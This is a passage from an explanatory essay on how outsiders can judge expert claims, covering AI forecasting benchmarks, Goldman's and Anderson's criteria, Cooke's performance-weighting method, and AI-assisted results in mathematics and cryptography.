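The descriptions also gave panelists who expected AI to stall completely no better option than "slow". Even "slow" progress included household robots that could load a dishwasher and AI that could do about half of freelance programming jobs that take around eight hours. The first version of the paper nevertheless described this answer as a plateau close to current abilities.

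### When AI would match the superforecasters

Forecasters have also predicted when AI will forecast as well as they do. *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need another 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on the ForecastBench test by 2028. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2033.

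The superforecasters expected AI to beat them sooner than anyone else did, but Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that many of them thought an early win for AI would mean little. Their forecast may therefore be less of a statement against interest than it looks. ForecastBench has many questions about weather, sport and financial data, which suit a machine, and it tests so many AI systems that one might win by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in playing down a win for AI, but anyone can check how the test works.

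By July 2026, several AI systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets. AI had roughly matched the superforecasters well before any group's median date for AI overtaking them, and much sooner than Silver expected. The institute called this parity rather than a clear win because the differences were small and the human forecasts dated from 2024.

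A more direct contest gave a similar result. In early 2026, ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems answered the same 99 new questions. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the AI team averaged −1.25 on a score equal to 100 times the natural logarithm of its probability for the correct answer divided by the professionals'. This means it typically gave the correct answer about 1% less probability than they did, a gap that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the score had been −20, or about 18% less. Individually, though, nine of the ten professionals still beat every AI system.

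ForecastBench's market questions raise a further doubt because they come with a recent market price, and a system could do fairly well by repeating it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 sets of forecasts with the price the forecasters had seen and found 442 significantly less accurate than the price. None was significantly more accurate after correction for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the price when tested alone.

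The superforecasters had seen the market prices too, so this does not show that the AI systems were cheating, but it does make their agreement with the market weaker evidence. On ForecastBench's accuracy scale, always answering 50% would score 50. Its own test models scored about 52 without the market price and about 68 with it, while copying the price would have scored 71. When such a model agrees with the market, someone who already knows the price learns very little from that agreement.

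## How an outsider can tell which experts to trust

Anyone can look up the ForecastBench scores and pick the better forecaster without knowing how either one works. Experts on new technologies rarely have a public record like this. Suppose the town councillor hears from two nuclear engineers. One says the new reactor will shut itself down safely if the pumps fail, and the other says it won't. She has to vote, and she doesn't know enough about reactors to judge who is right.

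In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two witnesses disagree about a crime. The juror did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman suggests five sources of similar evidence about experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials and other appraisals by people who know the field, any interests that might bias them, and their track records.

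### What a novice can observe

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice can't tell from her own knowledge whether it is true, and exoteric if she can. "This steel will stay tough after forty years of radiation" is esoteric for the councillor, while "the company has built only one of these reactors" may be exoteric. Most of the important steps in an engineer's argument are esoteric, so she can rarely follow it to its conclusion. But she can watch the engineers debate. If one answers every objection and the other answers none, Goldman thinks the first probably knows more.

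A good performance can also come from practice. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outperform real experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. If the reactor company would hire the best available speaker whether or not the reactor was safe, the speaker's victory has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

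The councillor can also count how many engineers take each side, although Goldman showed that extra supporters add nothing if they would repeat a false claim as readily as a true one. Levy adds that outsiders can't easily tell when experts depend on each other too much, because all scientists have to depend on each other to some extent. For example, a biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust and would doubt a new result that conflicted with it. Opponents of a consensus can call this groupthink, and only someone who knows the field can judge whether they are right.

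Credentials are easier to look up. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, since established experts give degrees to people who have learned the methods and facts they consider basic. So a degree is worth little if the field is unreliable. In *Appeals to Authority*, Battersby gives the example of nutrition, where advice keeps changing. He regards peer review as the best quick check on a published claim, but notes that reviewers usually don't see the original data and may reject papers that threaten their own theories. In long disputes, both sides tend to have impressive credentials. Levy mentions Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who sided with those casting doubt on climate science.

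The councillor may also be able to find out who pays each engineer, which matters because funding can distort even honest research. This helps most when only one side has an obvious interest. Levy points out that climate scientists need grants and want prestige, so their opponents can accuse them of bias too. It can also take some expertise to see why sponsored research is misleading, as when tobacco companies funded research into real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking.

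### Claims that anyone can check later

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. But if the councillor can't judge claims about reactors, it is hard to see how she could know which engineer's past claims were right.

He answers that a claim can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. His example is the claim that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Only someone with special knowledge can assess it today, but anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it that day by looking up. If an astronomer's predictions of this kind keep coming true, people who know no astronomy can conclude that the astronomer has some expertise they lack.

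A record of correct predictions can be very strong evidence of expertise when a lucky guess is unlikely. Suppose a town will have exactly one eclipse in the next hundred years. Someone who guessed the day would be right about one time in 36,500. If a competent astronomer would name the right day 95% of the time, a correct answer favours competence over guessing by about 35,000 to 1, while a correct answer to a yes-or-no question favours it by at most 2 to 1.

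Once novices have verified a few experts this way, Goldman says, they can extend some trust to the people those experts trained or recommend.

But the claims we can check may not be the ones we care about. Levy gives the example of a mechanic who replaces your brake pads. You can tell that the new pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, the councillor might learn that an engineer has repaired hundreds of pumps, but that is little evidence of how a new design will behave without pumps. She could ask to see the reactor shut itself down with the pumps off, but the Theranos demonstrations show that she would also need someone independent to confirm that the test was real. And no test this year will show how the pipes age over forty years.

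### Anderson's criteria

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic than Goldman. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that applying her criteria to claims about global warming is easy for anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web. The criteria ask for four judgments:

- Expertise: Anderson ranks people from laypeople at the bottom, through scientists trained in other fields, to active researchers in the field and finally its leaders.
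- Honesty: warning signs include conflicts of interest, plagiarism and a habit of misrepresenting opponents.
- Responsibility: good experts answer objections, share their data and submit their work to peer review before announcing it to the press.
- Consensus: laypeople can look for surveys of experts, reviews of the research and reports by national academies.

She illustrates responsibility with an imaginary exchange. Someone who denies evolution says no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist names a series of fossils that leads from a four-legged animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. You don't need to know anything about whales to see that the denier hasn't answered.

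This test works only on people who argue badly. If the denier had replied that some of those animals were reptiles, the reply would have looked like an answer, and most readers could not have told whether it was true.

The criteria are also harder to use when respectable institutions disagree. In 2015, Ghana's Food and Drugs Authority approved trials of Ebola vaccines, but the Ghana Academy of Arts and Sciences, a body of eminent scholars, objected that a trial was unsafe. Each institution spoke collectively, so the public couldn't easily look up the records of the individual scientists behind its statement. Most people heard about the dispute from newspapers and broadcasters, some of which sensationalised it. Parliament suspended the trials and approved them five months later, but by then they had lost momentum, and they never took place.

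Like Huemer, Anderson thinks laypeople should suspend judgment until experts agree, but the councillor has to vote even if they disagree. She also has to decide whether to act on an engineer's advice, not just whether to believe what he says. Bennett argues in *Judging Expert Trustworthiness* that following experts' recommendations raises difficulties for laypeople that believing their testimony does not.

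### Whether the criteria only spread existing trust

Levy thinks that people on both sides of a dispute already use criteria like Goldman's and Anderson's. They check credentials, but they count only credentials from institutions they trust. The criteria therefore help them extend their trust from old sources to new ones. Someone who starts with bad sources can apply the criteria carefully and end up trusting more bad sources. Levy argues that to do better, they would have to judge matters that only experts can judge, and they would be no more reliable than a physicist giving opinions on virology. He would rather change people's surroundings, for instance by making reliable news sources and real experts easier to find.

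This objection is strong when a public dispute has gone on for decades. As Levy says, if a simple check could settle such a dispute, people would probably have used it already. The disputes that last tend to be those where both sides look equally good to outsiders.

But disputes about new technologies are often too recent for this to have happened. The directors of Theranos, for example, could have learned a lot from simple questions they had not yet asked. Levy also seems to expect too much of the criteria. If good experts are even slightly more likely than bad ones to share their data, sharing data is some evidence that an expert is good, though it may not be enough to decide how the councillor should vote.

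### Giving experts a test

An outsider can also test experts before relying on them. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) reviews a method for this that Cooke had developed earlier. Experts first answer "seed" questions from their field. The assessor knows the answers, or will learn them soon, but the experts do not. The assessor then weights each expert's forecasts based on the expert's scores for calibration and informativeness.

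A seed question for the engineers might be how many years a certain pump lasted at another plant. Each engineer gives a low, a middle and a high number. These should leave a 5% chance that the true answer is below the low number, a 45% chance that it is between the low and middle numbers, a 45% chance that it is between the middle and high numbers, and a 5% chance that it is above the high number. The calibration score compares these four probabilities, *pᵢ*, with the shares of true answers that fell into the four intervals, *sᵢ*. For *N* questions, the assessor calculates

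$$2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

The measured difference is 0 if the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they move apart. The calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, so a score close to 0 suggests that the expert is poorly calibrated.

An engineer could get good calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the method also rewards informativeness. If *rᵢ* is the share of the plausible answers that lies in each interval, the informativeness score is

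$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The assessor chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score.

Here are invented results for three engineers who each answered 20 questions, assuming that every range sits in the middle of the plausible answers and that the cut-off excludes only the overconfident engineer.

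| Engineer | True answers in the four intervals | Share of plausible answers inside the range | Calibration | Informativeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 60% | 0.97 | 0.23 | 31% |
| Precise | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 30% | 0.62 | 0.79 | 69% |
| Overconfident | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 10% | 0.006 | 1.76 | 0% |

The overconfident engineer's ranges missed the true answer 8 times, when they should have missed about 2 times. The precise engineer's ranges missed 4 times, which could easily be bad luck. The precise engineer got the largest weight because those ranges were half as wide as the cautious engineer's.

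Suppose the councillor then asks how likely a new part is to last twenty years. The cautious engineer says 60%, the precise one 80% and the overconfident one 5%. The weighted average of their answers is 74%, while the simple average is 48%.

Cooke reports a large test of weighting experts by performance. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani used some of the seed questions in each study to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 45 of 62 studies (73%), and its score was typically about two and a half times as high.

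In an earlier, less favourable test by Clemen, performance weights came out ahead in only 9 of 14 studies. Clemen removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Cooke objects that removing a question raises the weight of the experts who got it wrong. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and it lands heads and tails equally often. Removing one tails result gives the 80% expert four times the other's weight, so the weighted forecast for the missing toss becomes 68% heads. This is a fair criticism of the test, but it also shows how unstable the weights can be. In one study with 23 questions, removing one question could change an expert's weight from 77% to anywhere between 41% and 100%.

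Calibration can also undervalue a useful expert. Cooke imagines two people forecasting rain. One is perfectly calibrated, so it rains on 55% of the days when he says 55%, on 65% of the days when he says 65%, and so on. The other uses the same percentages equally often, but it always rains when she says more than 50% and never rains when she says less. She is badly calibrated, so the classical model would favour him, even though anyone who had noticed her pattern could tell from her forecasts whether it would rain.

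For new technologies, the biggest problem is finding enough questions whose answers the experts don't already know. Cooke compares a perfectly calibrated expert with a severely overconfident one, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert has a 24% chance of getting the better calibration score with five questions and a 14% chance with ten. If the company has built only one reactor, even ten suitable questions may be hard to find.

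The assessor could ask about older reactors, but experts who know those well may not understand the new design. Questions about tests due next month would be more relevant, but they can't show who is good at predicting the next forty years. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, short-run accuracy did not show whose view of long-run risk to trust. Most of the evidence for Cooke's method has a similar limit. It comes from how well experts answered other seed questions, because the answers to the questions that decision-makers cared about usually came too late to use.

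### Vouching and checking

An expert who endorses a claim may have checked it or may only be vouching for it. Two episodes in the history of the Jacobian conjecture show how much it can matter whether the expert checked the claim and whether others can repeat the check.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions that take several numbers, combine them by adding and multiplying, and return the same number of numbers. According to the conjecture, you can always work out the input from the output if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same everywhere and isn't zero. In a 2004 email that Agol (2004) forwarded as *lectures on Jacobian conjecture*, the mathematician Mel Hochster announced that Carolyn Dean had proved the conjecture for two variables. Hochster knew that at least five incorrect proofs had been published, a figure also given in MathWorld's *Jacobian Conjecture*. He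 had spent about a hundred hours checking every detail and wrote, "It is correct." But according to Wikipedia's *Talk:Jacobian conjecture*, Dean's planned lectures never took place, and she was still trying to repair a flaw in the proof.

Hochster's endorsement was about as good as an endorsement can be, because he knew the field, had done the work and was aware of the earlier mistakes. Other mathematicians still had only his word until they could study the proof themselves.

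In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample in three variables, which he had found using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. It is a function that takes three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, and returns three. The last number it returns is

$$2x - 3x^2y - x^3z$$

- If the input is (0, 0, −1/4), this is 0.
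- If it is (1, −3/2, 13/2), this is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is 0.
- If it is (−1, 3/2, 13/2), this is −2 − 9/2 + 13/2, which is also 0.

The other two outputs match as well, so no one can tell from the output alone which of the three inputs produced it. A brief calculation also shows that the determinant is always −2, so the conjecture is false. Finding the function was much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao counts about 1,300 equations that had to hold at once, while a typical polynomial of this size has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

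Nobody had to take Alpöge's word for the result, so it matters little that he works for the company that built the AI, or that the announcement was, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, a very casual post on X. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result with a proof-checking program, and other computer-checked versions appeared on the day of the announcement. A novice can do the arithmetic above, but still relies on mathematicians to explain what the conjecture means. The case of two variables, which Dean worked on, remains open.

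Most results take more skill to check. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026) that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Novices can't repeat their work, but they can see that the checkers came from outside the company and had a proof to check. Their nine checks are much stronger evidence than nine signatures on a letter, because any of the mathematicians could have found a mistake. They may be weaker evidence than nine independent checks, since a gap subtle enough to fool one specialist could fool the others.

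Checking can also fail when there is nothing definite to check. HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that would resist attacks by quantum computers, survived two years of expert review. Then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved its key strength, as Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026). Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026), before anyone had put it into use.

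HAWK's reviewers had searched for attacks as well as vouching for it, but how much a failed search tells us depends on how good the searchers are at finding attacks. Suppose a scheme has a 50% chance of being secure, and human reviewers would find a serious weakness 80% of the time if there was one. Surviving their review has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the chance that the scheme is secure to 83%. If AI-assisted attackers would find a serious weakness 95% of the time, surviving their attacks has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises the chance from 50% to 95%. Surviving expert review can therefore be stronger evidence in some years than in others, so a listener should ask what tools the reviewers had.

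### When a credential becomes cheap

A credential is evidence of expertise only if it is hard to get without the expertise. Published papers used to meet this condition fairly well in theoretical computer science, but AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee of STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, gave this as a reason for new rules. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. In November 2026 the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 in earlier years.

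Suppose that before AI, 80% of people who understood a subject could get a paper on it accepted, compared with 5% of people who didn't. Those who understood it were then 16 times as likely to succeed. If AI raises the figures to 90% and 60%, they are only 1.5 times as likely. For an outsider who starts out 50% confident that an author understands the subject, an accepted paper would have raised that confidence to 94% before AI, but would raise it to only 60% now.

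Older papers keep their value as credentials because their authors did not have this help. In *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), Lance Fortnow describes a group of theory faculty who have advised hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

The videos and tests are meant to measure understanding directly, because papers are now a poor sign of it. They may work better than counting papers, but a candidate can also rehearse an explanation, and a novice watching the video would have trouble telling rehearsal from understanding. A paper's result may still be correct and important even if its author doesn't understand it. A computer-checked proof is just as good if its author can't explain it, but the author's name on it is then a weaker reason to trust what they say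 about anything else.
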